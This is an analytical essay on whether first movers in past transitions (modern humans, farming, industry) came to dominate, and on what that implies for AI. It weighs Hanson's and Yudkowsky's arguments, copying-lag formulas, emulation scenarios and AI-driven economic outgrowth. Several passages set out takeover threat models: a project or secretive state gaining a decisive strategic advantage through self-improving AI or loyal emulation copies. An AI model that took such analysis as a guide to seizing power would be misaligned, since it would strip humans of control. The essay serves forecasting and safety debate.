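Hanson restated his position in *AI risk, again* (2023). He accepted that each of the human, farming and industrial revolutions probably came from a single underlying innovation. But he wrote that large parts of the world then "exploded together", whereas people who fear AI imagine one tiny part suddenly exterminating the rest.

A reader replied that a small population had taken over in every transition. The reader roughly estimated that humans began with perhaps a few thousand people in part of East Africa, farming with 100,000 to a million in Mesopotamia, and industry with a few million in Britain. Other kinds of human are gone except for some shared genes, and few hunter-gatherers remain. The reader added that these takeovers count as sudden by the standard Hanson applies in his own work on growth, and that only a much stricter standard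 would exclude them.

The reader's reply is good for the first case. A few thousand founders is roughly right for the ancestors of non-Africans, and "exploded together" is a poor description of what happened to the Neanderthals. But for farming, the reader confuses the success of an innovation with the success of the people who had it first. Farming took over the world from at least 11 centres, and foragers became rare partly because some of their children became farmers. Farmers are now a hundred times rarer than they used to be, as the reader points out, but their descendants are still here and do other work.

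The reader's founding groups grow from thousands to millions, but the world's population grew too. A founding group of 100,000 to a million would have been 2.5% to 25% of the about 4 million people alive just before farming. Britain had 1.4% of the world's people in 1700, so there is no sign that each transition began with a larger share of the world's people than the one before.

### How much three cases can show

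Even a perfect decline across three cases would be weak evidence. If the size of the gain were unrelated to the date, three different gains would fall in descending order by chance one time in six. The odds would be one in 24 for four cases and one in 120 for five. Being able to choose the measure weakens the evidence further. With three unrelated measures to choose from, someone would find a steady decline in at least one of them by chance 42% of the time. The real measures are partly related, so the true figure is lower, but measuring descendants, output or power clearly gives different results.

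It is also uncertain whether these were separate events at all. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that growth had accelerated continuously, because more people produce more ideas and better technology supports more people. Ben Garfinkel tested this in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* by fitting

growth rate = *a* × *P*^*b*

to estimates of the world's population, *P*, since 10,000 BCE. Roodman fitted the same form of equation to output, and continuous acceleration requires a *b* above zero. As Garfinkel added later and later data, *b* did not become clearly greater than zero until about 1750. When he gave more weight to estimates that covered longer periods, it was above zero for most of the earlier span too, but mainly because of a single data point, for 10,000 to 5,000 BCE.

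Including the last two centuries doesn't help, because a single lasting jump in growth would also make *b* positive. The early data are also very poor. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the comments. The world's population grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up well before industry. But Christiano conceded that the population estimate for the year 1 could easily be badly wrong. If the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a much more plausible growth of about 100-fold over the earlier period. He also objected that a model with three exponentials has more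 parameters to adjust and still fits the data after 1500 very badly.

The same estimates can support either a series of growth modes or continuous acceleration. Hanson mostly used De Long's figures for his growth modes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also uses them, but finds that the growth rate rises roughly in line with the size of the economy. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

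Garfinkel's best argument for a distinct industrial transition is where it happened. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, even though China had something like 30 times as many people. If more people simply meant more ideas, China should have been far ahead.

Christiano suggested that world growth can seem to jump when a small group outgrows everyone else. Suppose a group with 1% of world output grows by 3% a year and the rest of the world grows by 0.1%. World growth is then about 0.13%. After about 84 years, the group has a tenth of world output and world growth is about 0.4%. After 160 years, it has half and world growth is about 1.5%. World growth has risen about twelvefold, although the growth rates of the group and the rest of the world have stayed the same.

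We can't tell from world growth how unequal a transition was, whichever side is right about the shape of the curve, because the world total would follow the same curve if every region had sped up together. If growth did accelerate continuously, we would have to ask how far the fastest-growing group in each period pulled ahead, but for most of history the regional data are too poor to tell.

A head start can also have little effect on total output. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the same discussion that a great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed the total, because nearly all output came from farming. A first mover may therefore have led for a long time before world growth changed noticeably.

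### The outside view and the weak inside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to use such a record. Hanson took the "outside view", a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo. It means forecasting from how similar cases turned out, such as how late other buildings were, whereas an "inside view" relies on the details of the case at hand, such as the plan for a new building. Because first movers had gained less and less, Hanson expected the next transition to be only moderately unequal. He warned that people would find excuses for treating it as an exception.

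Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, accepted that the outside view works best for familiar kinds of problem, where planners tend to be too optimistic. But he thought that when the underlying causes change, people end up arguing about which past cases are similar. They should then take a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about the causes and drawing only loose conclusions where the evidence is lopsided.

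Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips. Human engineers design the chips, so the pace depends partly on how fast humans think. He argued that progress ought to speed up, even after decades of steady doubling, if better minds running a million times faster did the work, though he would not predict by how much.

In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson wrote that the inside and outside views are typically of roughly comparable value. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes did not continue, Hanson said the chance of it ending was between a quarter and a half. Yet he gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky gave it over 10%. A series that may well end can't by itself justify a figure below 1%, so Hanson's confidence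 must have come mostly from his economic arguments about how innovation works.

Yudkowsky later named another problem, "reference class tennis", in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One writer had dismissed an intelligence explosion because beliefs in a coming new world had supposedly never come true. Hanson's list of transitions suggested another one was due. These two outside views led to opposite forecasts. A commenter on the post suggested describing the past events without a shared label such as "singularity", and thought farming would then seem to imply very little about self-improving AI.

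The historian Ian Morris, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, prefers to start from long-run trends but wants to understand what drives and disrupts them. He describes a turkey that gets corn every morning for 300-odd days and concludes that mornings are safe, then is killed by the farmer on Thanksgiving. More mornings of corn would not have helped the turkey predict this, because it didn't know why the farmer was feeding it.

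But the weak inside view has no track record either. Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which it had contradicted a simple extrapolation. He called the first replicator a break that no one could have predicted from a trend, and doubted that he would have foreseen birds or humans by reasoning about causes.

Reasoning from causes seems more useful here, because outcomes varied so much within a single transition. Incoming food producers contributed no detectable ancestry at one site in northern China and nearly all of it in parts of Europe. An average for "farming" leaves out the local conditions that produced this difference. Hanson's forecast is also only as reliable as his explanation of the trend, which he attributed partly to people's growing ability to share information.

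### If someone else had won

The first mover's identity can matter even if it gained little. At the origin of life, a different winner might have changed the chemistry of everything that followed, since all known organisms use nearly the same genetic code, inherited from the one surviving lineage. It is much less clear that the larger forms of life would have been different. Multicellular bodies evolved dozens of times, so something like them may have been likely with other chemistry too.

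Among humans, how much a different winner would have changed history depends on which rival we imagine. If relatives of the people who lived at Ranis had become the ancestors of today's Europeans, probably little would have changed, since they were also *Homo sapiens*. A world of Neanderthals is much harder to picture. They made complicated tools, but *Homo sapiens* took more than 250,000 years to start farming, and we don't know whether Neanderthals ever would have.

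Farming would almost certainly have begun without any particular group, since people in so many regions started it. Which plants and animals people had mattered more than who started. The Aztecs and Incas had no horses, so thousands of years after farming began, their armies had to face Spanish cavalry on foot. If foragers in Europe had copied farming faster, their descendants would have held much more of the land, though probably with the same crops.

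The Industrial Revolution could have come at a very different time. Garfinkel reports that when Roodman reran his growth model from 10,000 BCE with random shocks, growth took off before the year 1 in about a quarter of the runs. Christiano guessed that if the model started from the year 1000, the standard deviation of the takeoff date would be about 500 to 1,000 years. The model leaves out a lot, including geography. Garfinkel finds it very plausible that the Industrial Revolution would have happened much later without the Americas.

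If France or Belgium had industrialised first, its neighbours would probably have copied it within decades, as Britain's did. The main difference would have been whose language, law and empire spread furthest. If China had been first, European states would probably never have controlled most of the world's land.

Garfinkel thinks that by the eighteenth century China was unlikely to have an industrial revolution. He cites estimates that its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, while income per head fell by about a quarter, and says that almost all economic historians doubt one was coming. Christiano thinks China had a good chance of another highly innovative period within 500 years, like the one around the year 1000, when by one estimate it made about as much iron as Europe did in 1700.

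Morris built an index of social development partly to find out whether the West's lead came from ancient causes or a recent accident. When he extended the lines for East and West into the future, they met in 2103, though he does not take the exact year seriously. If they did meet around then, Europe's industrial lead over Asia would have lasted about three centuries.

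## What makes the spread of outcomes large or small

A first mover's gain depends mainly on how much faster it grows than its rivals and how long they take to copy it, as with the valley farmers and the hill foragers. A simple formula combines these two factors and shows why neither a long head start nor very fast growth alone is enough to predict the outcome.

### A model of the copying lag

Suppose that the first mover grows at a rate *g*₁ and everyone else at *g*₀, until the rivals copy the innovation after a lag of *L* years. From then on, they all grow at the same rate. The first mover's odds, the ratio of its size to everyone else's, end up larger by a factor of

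*e*^((*g*₁ − *g*₀)*L*),

where *e* is about 2.718. An advantage of 1 percentage point a year for 80 years, about the time industry took to get from Britain to the Continent, gives *e*^0.8, or 2.2. An advantage of only 0.1 point for 5,000 years, about as long as modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe, gives *e*^5, or 148. A group that began with 1% of the population would have 2.2% after the 80 years and 60% after the 5,000.

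Growth in the old mode is often slow enough to ignore. In that case, if the lag lasts *k* doubling times of the new mode, the first mover doubles *k* times before anyone copies it, and its odds grow by a factor of 2^*k*. For a given *k*, the length of a doubling makes no difference. The table compares farming, industry and an imaginary mode that doubles every month.

| Doubling time | Three doubling times | Gain in odds if the lag is three doubling times | Gain in odds if the lag is 45 years |
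|---|---|---|---|
| 900 years (farming) | 2,700 years | 8 | 1.04 |
| 15 years (industry) | 45 years | 8 | 8 |
| 1 month (imaginary) | 3 months | 8 | over 10^162 |

Nothing could grow by a factor of 10^162, but the last column shows why speed alone doesn't determine the spread of outcomes. Faster growth makes a transition more unequal only if copying doesn't speed up with it.

The formula also shows how long a lead a small group would need to reach half of the total. A group that starts with 10% has to double about three times before anyone copies it. A group that starts with 1% needs nearly seven doublings, and one that starts with one millionth of the total needs 20. Britain had 1.4% of the world's people in 1700, so it would have needed six doublings.

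The formula leaves out war, limits on land, and trade, all of which mattered in the actual cases. War lets a group gain by taking from its rivals, as the Spaniards did in Mexico without having a faster-growing economy than the Aztecs. Limited land caps growth, and foragers who learn to farm after others have filled the land have nowhere to expand. Trade can enrich or ruin people who never copy the innovation.

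Followers often grow faster than the leader once they have the new methods, as Germany did after 1860, so the formula gives the lead at its peak.

### Hanson's three reasons for a falling advantage

*Outside View of Singularity* offers three reasons first movers might have gained less with each transition: doubling times spanned fewer generations, people became better at sharing information, and competitors grew more dependent on one another.

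At 29 years per generation, one doubling took about 8,000 generations in the foraging era, 31 in the farming era and half a generation in the industrial era. This difference doesn't affect the formula's result, because the formula assumes that a group can grow as fast as the new mode allows. But the number of children people can have also limits a group's growth. An advantage of 5.5% per generation, enough to replace the Neanderthals in 170 generations, multiplies the odds by 5.3 over 31 generations and by 1.03 over half a generation.

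This helps explain why industry brought such a small gain in ancestry. It doesn't apply to output, because birth rates don't limit how fast factories multiply. Europe and the United States raised their odds in manufacturing about 20-fold.

Hanson's argument also assumes that the lag is a roughly fixed number of doubling times, but it varied even within the industrial transition. At 1.5% annual growth, British income per head doubled every 47 years. Germany lagged by about one doubling time, and South Korea, which started two centuries late, lagged by more than four.

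There is better evidence that **information sharing** makes outcomes less unequal. Foragers who learned to farm early, as at Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa in Morocco, were not displaced, while those who had little contact with farmers mostly were. Germany copied British industry within decades, partly because skilled workers could travel. But Neanderthals disappeared even though they could have learned from *Homo sapiens*, so the ability to share information helps only if people use it in time.

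Sharing has not increased steadily since the beginning of life, either. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis by taking in a cyanobacterium, more than a billion years before a species barrier kept chimpanzees from acquiring the human brain. The trend is much clearer among humans, though Hanson describes a possible exception in *Compulsory Licensing Of Backroom IT?*. He discusses firms whose in-house software is so good that it increases inequality between firms, and asks whether the law should make them license it to their rivals. People usually replied that software written for one firm is very hard to transfer to another.

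**Interdependence** protects some rivals and not others. Raw cotton growers gained from the success of British mills because they supplied the mills, whereas Indian weavers lost most of their market because they made the same product. Livestock, an extreme example of successful dependence, multiplied because humans needed them.

Dependence protects a partner only while it lasts, as Tlaxcala found once Cortés had defeated the Aztecs.

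### A longer list of factors

Hanson's post *Friendliness Factors*, part of his published debate with Yudkowsky, lists 15 things that affect how unequally competitors fare. He imagined several firms designing the next lawnmower or mobile phone and asked how much better the best product would be than the second best, the average and the worst.

Some factors concern resources. Performance varies more if firms start with unequal resources, if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if everyone works longer before the results count. It also varies more if the first firm to arrive can easily seize and defend something valuable. Farmland is a historical example, because a family that has cleared a field can usually keep others off it.

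If quality follows a bell curve, having more competitors produces, on average, a better winner with a smaller lead. The best of 10 firms will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and 0.54 ahead of the second best. With 100 firms, the best will be 2.5 above the mean but only 0.36 ahead of the second best. Hanson notes that anyone who cares mainly about how good the winner is should want more variance.

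When information leaks, rivals copy the best firm, which reduces the spread of outcomes. Shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Legal barriers can prevent leaks, though Britain's ban on the emigration of artisans mostly failed. Hanson thinks firms that own shares in one another would accept more unequal results but also share more information.

Interdependence also reduces the spread, since a winner that buys from other firms passes some of its gains on to them. Hanson uses similar reasoning in a later post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, to explain why Marx and Engels were wrong to expect one monopolist in each industry. Firms are better off making things themselves when the work needs close coordination or when contracts with outsiders are hard to write. Otherwise they are usually better off buying, which limits how much one firm takes over.

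**Niches** let competitors survive side by side. Rhodopsin and chlorophyll systems do better at different light levels, and the foragers of the Rhine–Meuse wetlands lived on land that suited fishing better than ploughing. The spread of outcomes is also smaller if users hardly notice differences in quality. But with network effects, people may choose a product just because others use it, which can keep an inferior one in the lead.

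Modern electronics show how many niches a market can have. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) studied 1.74 million records of components from two distributors' catalogues. It compared each component with the best available in its year, defined as roughly the top 1% on a given feature. For the typical feature, only 1.46% of products reached three quarters of that level. The catalogues don't record unit sales, but manufacturers evidently find it worthwhile to offer products far below the best available.

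Finally, societies can place **limits on winners**, for example through antitrust law. Yudkowsky added that such limits depend on how well anyone can monitor and enforce them. Competitors can also agree in advance to share the proceeds, but this works only if the agreement is binding. Competitors that don't want a superior position will probably not get one.

Yudkowsky also expected more variation among competitors whose designs differ fundamentally, and more sharing among competitors with similar values, especially if coming second is nearly as good as winning. He added that if a successful competitor divides into many different ones, there may be a family of winners, as happened with the descendants of the first cell.

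He put most weight on what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's laboratory did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea, and that cumulative advantage should probably be split into several parts.

Yudkowsky also distinguished designs from resources that only one party can use. Without patents, any number of mills can use the same design for a spinning machine, but two farmers can't plough the same field. This helps explain why European farmers replaced so many foragers while British industrialists did not replace Germans. A rival who fully learns the new method can still lose if the first mover already holds the land.

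### Why a few large steps matter

Hanson's list also includes lumpy design, which means that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Suppose a firm's success at any one step typically varies by 50%, and the quality of its product is its average success across *n* independent steps. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so quality varies by only 50%/√*n*.

| How quality depends on the steps | Typical variation in quality |
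|---|---|
| 1 step | 50% |
| 4 equal steps | 25% |
| 100 equal steps | 5% |
| 10,000 equal steps | 0.5% |
| 100 steps, one of which counts for half | 25% |
| 100 equal steps with a correlation of 0.2 | 23% |

If one step among a hundred is crucial, outcomes vary as much as if there were only four equal steps. Correlation between steps has nearly as large an effect. A firm with better engineers will tend to do better at every step, and adding steps doesn't remove that advantage.

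*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, applies this reasoning to technical progress. If solutions to different subproblems can substitute for one another, overall progress is a sum of partly independent contributions, so it varies less. If every subproblem has to be solved, a breakthrough in one leaves another as the bottleneck. In either case, a large jump in progress on one subproblem need not cause a jump in overall progress.

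When each step multiplies the result of the one before, as in growth, the 1/√*n* rule does not apply, and more steps make the spread wider. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, simulated 100 companies that each started with $1,000. Each company's value rose by about 1% a month on average, plus or minus a random amount, typically 18.6%. The ten most valuable companies held 31% of the total after two years and 67% after ten, although none had any lasting advantage. The company in second place after four years was 28th after ten.

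Many small improvements narrow the spread of outcomes if they all contribute to one product, but can widen it if they accumulate over time. Leaks largely determine which happens, because no single firm can accumulate a long run of improvements if rivals copy each one as it appears.

Small steps can also lead to a sudden jump. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page about Hanson's use of the term, describes a hypothetical machine that hardly improves until the last missing part is in place. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives a similar example from transatlantic travel. Aircraft improved gradually for years before one could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was already about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner.

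### How lumpy is innovation?

Hanson argued in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, with nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as possible exceptions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gave the example of locomotives. The best locomotives improved in steps, but the biggest steps made up only a small part of the total improvement.

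The broadest evidence on jumps in performance comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). It examined 38 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly broke with the trend and represented more than a century of progress. On average, jumps of this size accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the typical figure is probably lower. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies.

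A jump in performance doesn't necessarily give anyone power over rivals. The ten events include nuclear weapons. Over a thousand years, earlier explosives had gone from about half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But the ten events also include the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, which lost money for years.

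Innovation seems to come in larger jumps in individual parts than in whole technologies. In a study of 29 features of electronic components, M'Hamdi and Jeong defined a substantial advance as a rise of more than about 26% between observations. Nearly 78% of such advances were complete within a year, and the first step supplied 79% of the improvement over three years. The 79% figure is somewhat inflated because they counted only periods that began with a large step. By contrast, *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) reports that whole fields of technology improve at a steady exponential rate, with no statistically reliable jumps in performance. The two findings are compatible if jumps in different parts come at different times and average out.

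The financial rewards are much more unequal. Scherer and colleagues collected data on the share of total value that went to the most successful tenth of innovations or companies.

| Group | Share of value in the top tenth |
|---|---|
| Patents licensed by six American universities | 92–93% |
| German patents kept for their full term | 88% |
| Technology companies about ten years after selling shares to the public | 62% |
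| New drugs of the 1970s | 55% |
| New drugs of the early 1980s | 48% |

Rewards were concentrated in a minority of innovations, but not in one or two, so this contradicts Hanson less than it seems to. The top tenth of the German patents includes 77 inventions, and Adobe, the most successful of the 110 technology companies, accounted for about 15% of the final value. The data also leave out the many small improvements that nobody patents, and a patent can be valuable because it keeps rivals out, so differences in reward overstate differences in technical merit.

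The skew still weakens the argument from averaging. Among the most valuable innovations in most of these groups, the number worth at least *V* falls roughly as *V*^−*a*, with *a* below 1. If that pattern continued without limit, the average would never settle, however many innovations we included, because we would always eventually find another one large enough to shift it. Scherer and Harhoff (2000) conclude in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* that even a large portfolio of projects remains risky.

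With such a pattern, the best innovation is typically *e*^(1/*a*) times as valuable as the second best, regardless of how many compete. For the German patents, where *a* is about 0.87, the factor is 3.2.

New kinds of product are riskier than improvements to old ones. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* models firms that build on a general-purpose technology, which has uses across much of the economy. Similar firms that make small improvements gain in proportion to their existing business, so their relative sizes hardly change. Firms that try something novel spend more, and their returns are uncertain but potentially large. *'Inequality' of innovation* (Marsili and Salter, 2005) also found that the distribution of returns in Dutch manufacturing depended on how novel the innovation was. Transitions consist largely of novel uses, so everyday product improvements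 may be a poor guide to them.

Hanson's main evidence that fields don't differ much in lumpiness is how citations are spread across scientific papers. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and found nearly the same curve in every field. On that curve, the top tenth of papers would get about 44% of citations. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) reports similar curves for different journals, fields and institutions. *Science of science* (2022), however, describes later work that found real differences between some fields.

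Citations are an indirect measure of progress. Scientists are more likely to cite papers that others already cite, so popularity can build on itself as it did in the experimental music market. Hanson also concedes that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field. If so, the best paper in a slow field would get as many citations as the best in a revolutionary one, and citations would be equally unequal in every field. He thinks this is unlikely, but the possibility makes the similarity between fields weak evidence that their advances are equally lumpy.

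### Which factors separate the cases

The table compares seven contests by whether the rivals could copy the innovation and whether they were fighting over something that only one side could have.

| Contest | Copying by rivals | Exclusive resource | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees | impossible | some land | humans far more powerful, chimpanzees left in forests |
| *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals | possible but apparently too slow | hunting land | 97–99% replacement outside Africa |
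| Farmers and foragers, most of Europe | mostly too slow | farmland | 70–100% replacement |
| Farmers and foragers, Rhine–Meuse wetlands | partial, over centuries | little good farmland | about 50–60% replacement |
| Farmers and foragers, Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa | within a few centuries | unclear | 0–10% replacement |
| Britain and Germany | about 50 years | little | British lead in manufacturing per head down to 1.4-fold by 1913 |
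| Britain and South Asia | early factories, slow wider use | markets and political control | British lead in income per head up to 7.3-fold by 1913, small gain in ancestry |

The best predictor of the outcome in these cases is whether rivals copied the innovation in time. Exclusive resources matter next most, because they can make late copying useless. Niches explain some of the remaining differences, such as the survival of chimpanzees and the slow change in the wetlands. But these causes overlap, so we can't tell from seven cases how much each one contributed. For example, poor farmland gave the wetland foragers both a niche and more time to learn.

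Whether an innovation came in one large lump or many small steps explains less of the difference between the cases than the debate over lumpiness suggests. Farming developed in small steps, yet it led to something close to a takeover in Europe, where foragers met the whole system at once. An innovation that developed gradually can therefore reach everyone but its developers as one large lump.

Several factors can both widen and narrow the spread of outcomes. Faster growth gives a first mover more doublings per year, but it may also make the innovation easier to notice and more rewarding to copy. Shared standards help rivals catch up, while the network effects that often come with them can keep users with the leader. Cheap transport helps skilled workers spread the leader's methods, but it also helps the leader's goods and armies reach places that have not yet copied those methods.

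## Does the pattern carry over to machine intelligence?

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry did. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could then do the same.

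The audience voted 45 to 40 in favour before the debate and 33 to 32 against after it, according to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), an online discussion of the event. Yudkowsky lost thirteen votes and Hanson lost seven, so the main effect was that fewer people took a side.

Hanson told the audience that farming had spread about half through the first farmers and half through locals who copied and intermarried with them. Ancient DNA studies have since raised the estimate of the farmers' share to 70–100% in most of Europe. This makes the motion harder to defend if the comparison is with a single region, but it is much easier to defend if the comparison is with the whole world, because no farming centre supplied most of the world's later population.

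### A car or a city

Yudkowsky pictured a small team that combines a few deep insights with published research and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement". He thought about ten more major insights might be enough, because the human genome is too small to hold a very complicated design for a brain. He also noted that AI teams of the time mostly wrote their own code and borrowed little from one another, much as species don't share genes.

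Hanson compared intelligence to New York, which is better than other cities in thousands of small ways and has no single part that makes it better. Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, a machine with a particular function. Hanson replied that the first car inventors could ignore one another, but a car industry needs suppliers, filling stations and repair shops that fit together. He expected AI developers to adopt common standards for the same reason, and then to share improvements. In his view, a machine working in isolation would have to rediscover what the rest of the world already knew.

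In a summary written after the debate and included in his and Yudkowsky's debate book, Hanson tried to state what would have to be true for Yudkowsky to be right. Many powerful insights into thinking in general would have to be still undiscovered, and a mind would have to be restructured before it could use them. Humans would then be unable to use them, just as chimpanzees could not acquire the human brain. The first AI built around one of these insights might then find the next one faster than all other research teams combined.

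Hanson doubted that many such insights exist. Experienced AI researchers had told him that new designs are nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and most successes had come when computers became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. He explained the human lead over chimpanzees by culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough of it. He also refused to count fast computers or easily edited software as an advantage for the leader, because every competing AI team has them.

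This last point is convincing for a contest between AI developers. A rival that learns of the insight can rebuild its own AI, even though its human staff can't rebuild their brains. But developers could stay as close together as Britain and Germany while all of their machines pulled ahead of humans, as humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky said that even if no project pulled ahead, people whose biological brains nobody could upgrade would still be left behind. The motion did not cover that kind of takeover.

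### Brain emulation and the problem of the last step

Hanson did concede one way a small lead might become a large one. In whole-brain emulation, engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. The emulation would be useless until it was fully right, but then it would work as well as the person whose brain was scanned, and its owners could copy it.

How much the first team gains depends on whether scanning, computing power or models of brain cells are ready last. If scanning is last, many groups will see success coming and probably form a large consortium to pay for the final scan. If computing power is last, the first emulations will be expensive and spread slowly. The dangerous case is a good model of brain cells arriving last, when computers are already cheap. That advance is hard to predict, and the team that makes it could run a huge number of emulations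 almost at once. Hanson thought it relatively unlikely that computing would be so cheap by then.

In 2008 he had described the more ordinary case, in which dozens of groups would try to build an emulation once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He could not see how the winner would be much more than a year ahead of the next group. The winner might make trillions in profit, and its country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but secrets would leak and others would catch up.

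Yudkowsky mentioned an analysis in which Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the 2008 debate, suggested that whoever had emulations that ran 10% faster would soon control the entire market. Hanson replied that products compete in many ways at once, so being 10% better in one way seldom makes much difference. Yudkowsky himself cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst took ten years to go out of business. He conceded the point for real markets, but only because they are inefficient.

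### States that keep secrets

Shulman's main objection was that Hanson had been thinking about firms. In comments printed in the Hanson and Yudkowsky book, Shulman imagined a government with much of the world's computing hardware and a secret emulation project. It would scan a few experts chosen for skill and loyalty, then make millions of copies. It could test the copies' loyalty exhaustively and regularly replace them with saved earlier versions. Cartels usually break up because their members want different things, but the copies would all start with the same aims.

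Hanson answered that twins quarrel and ideologues split into factions. He also thought Shulman was assuming total war, although war had become rarer. He saw emulation as like any other technology that beats competitors by costing less, and thought firms and countries would adopt it for profit. Shulman replied that profit would not protect people whose work was worth less than the cost of keeping them alive. He did not think war was inevitable, and he wanted treaties backed by inspection, much as Baruch had proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

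Shulman pointed out that organisations often keep technical secrets for a few months, and that armed forces keep them for much longer when their staff believe in the cause. The Manhattan Project had more trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union than from Germany, partly because many of its scientists sympathised with communism. A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* added that a four-year gap, like the one between the American and Soviet bombs, would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion.

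Hanson replied that human projects leak far more than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but the barrier between species is the most extreme case. A state would not need one as strong if its economy could double several times before the secret got out.

### How long a lead has to last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the outcome Yudkowsky feared a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that one project has a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. His reasoning about when this could happen is close to the copying-lag formula. If machines go from roughly human to far superhuman ability within days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to be going through the change at the same time, but several probably will be if it takes decades. Between these extremes, the result depends on the gap between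 the leader and the runner-up, which in past technology races was usually between a few months and a few years.

Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration against Garfinkel, expects a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined this to mean that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argues that somebody will build a slightly worse system before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful one, and that people will already be using it. He doesn't accept the jump from chimpanzees to humans as a counterexample. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so a large gain could be easy to make and still not happen, whereas AI developers are constantly looking for such gains.

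Growth that is gradual by Christiano's definition could still make a short lead very valuable. The table uses the copying-lag formula to show how much a leader's odds would increase if it were in the new growth mode and everyone else did not grow at all.

| Length of lead | Output doubles every 15 years | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.006 | 1.1 | 3 |
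| Four months | 1.02 | 1.3 | 16 |
| One year | 1.05 | 2 | 4,096 |
| Four years | 1.2 | 16 | over 10^14 |

Hanson's own figures make his one-year lead look less harmless. If growth sped up again as much as it did with farming and industry, output would double every three weeks to three months. A leader with a year of such growth to itself would multiply its odds by between 16 and 100,000. But Hanson expected the first emulations to be very expensive, and he thought regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. Much of the lead could then run out before fast growth began.

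### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson asked in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. In the copying-lag formula, the leader stops gaining once its rivals have the innovation, but Davidson's mechanism can work even if every country gets the innovation on the same day.

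If machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who then produce more output. Growth becomes faster as the economy gets larger. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, but suppose it does. In Davidson's simplest version, a country's output after time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*),

where *Y*₀ is its output at the start and *k* is the same for every country. It follows that a country's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

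Suppose that one country starts with 60% of world output, another has the remaining 40%, and they neither trade nor share technology. When the first has grown tenfold, it has 86% of the total, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the first country's share would have stayed at 60%. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

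The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded with one another as a bloc, they would grow faster than an isolated United States. So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that level. He estimates that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Eight times a quarter would exceed total world output, so the rise has to be in odds, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73%.

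This estimate is sensitive to the figure for Britain. On Maddison's estimates, Britain's odds in world output rose only 3.3-fold between 1700 and 1870. The same increase would take the United States to 52% of world output, barely past the threshold. A bloc would have less trouble, since America and its allies already produce more than half.

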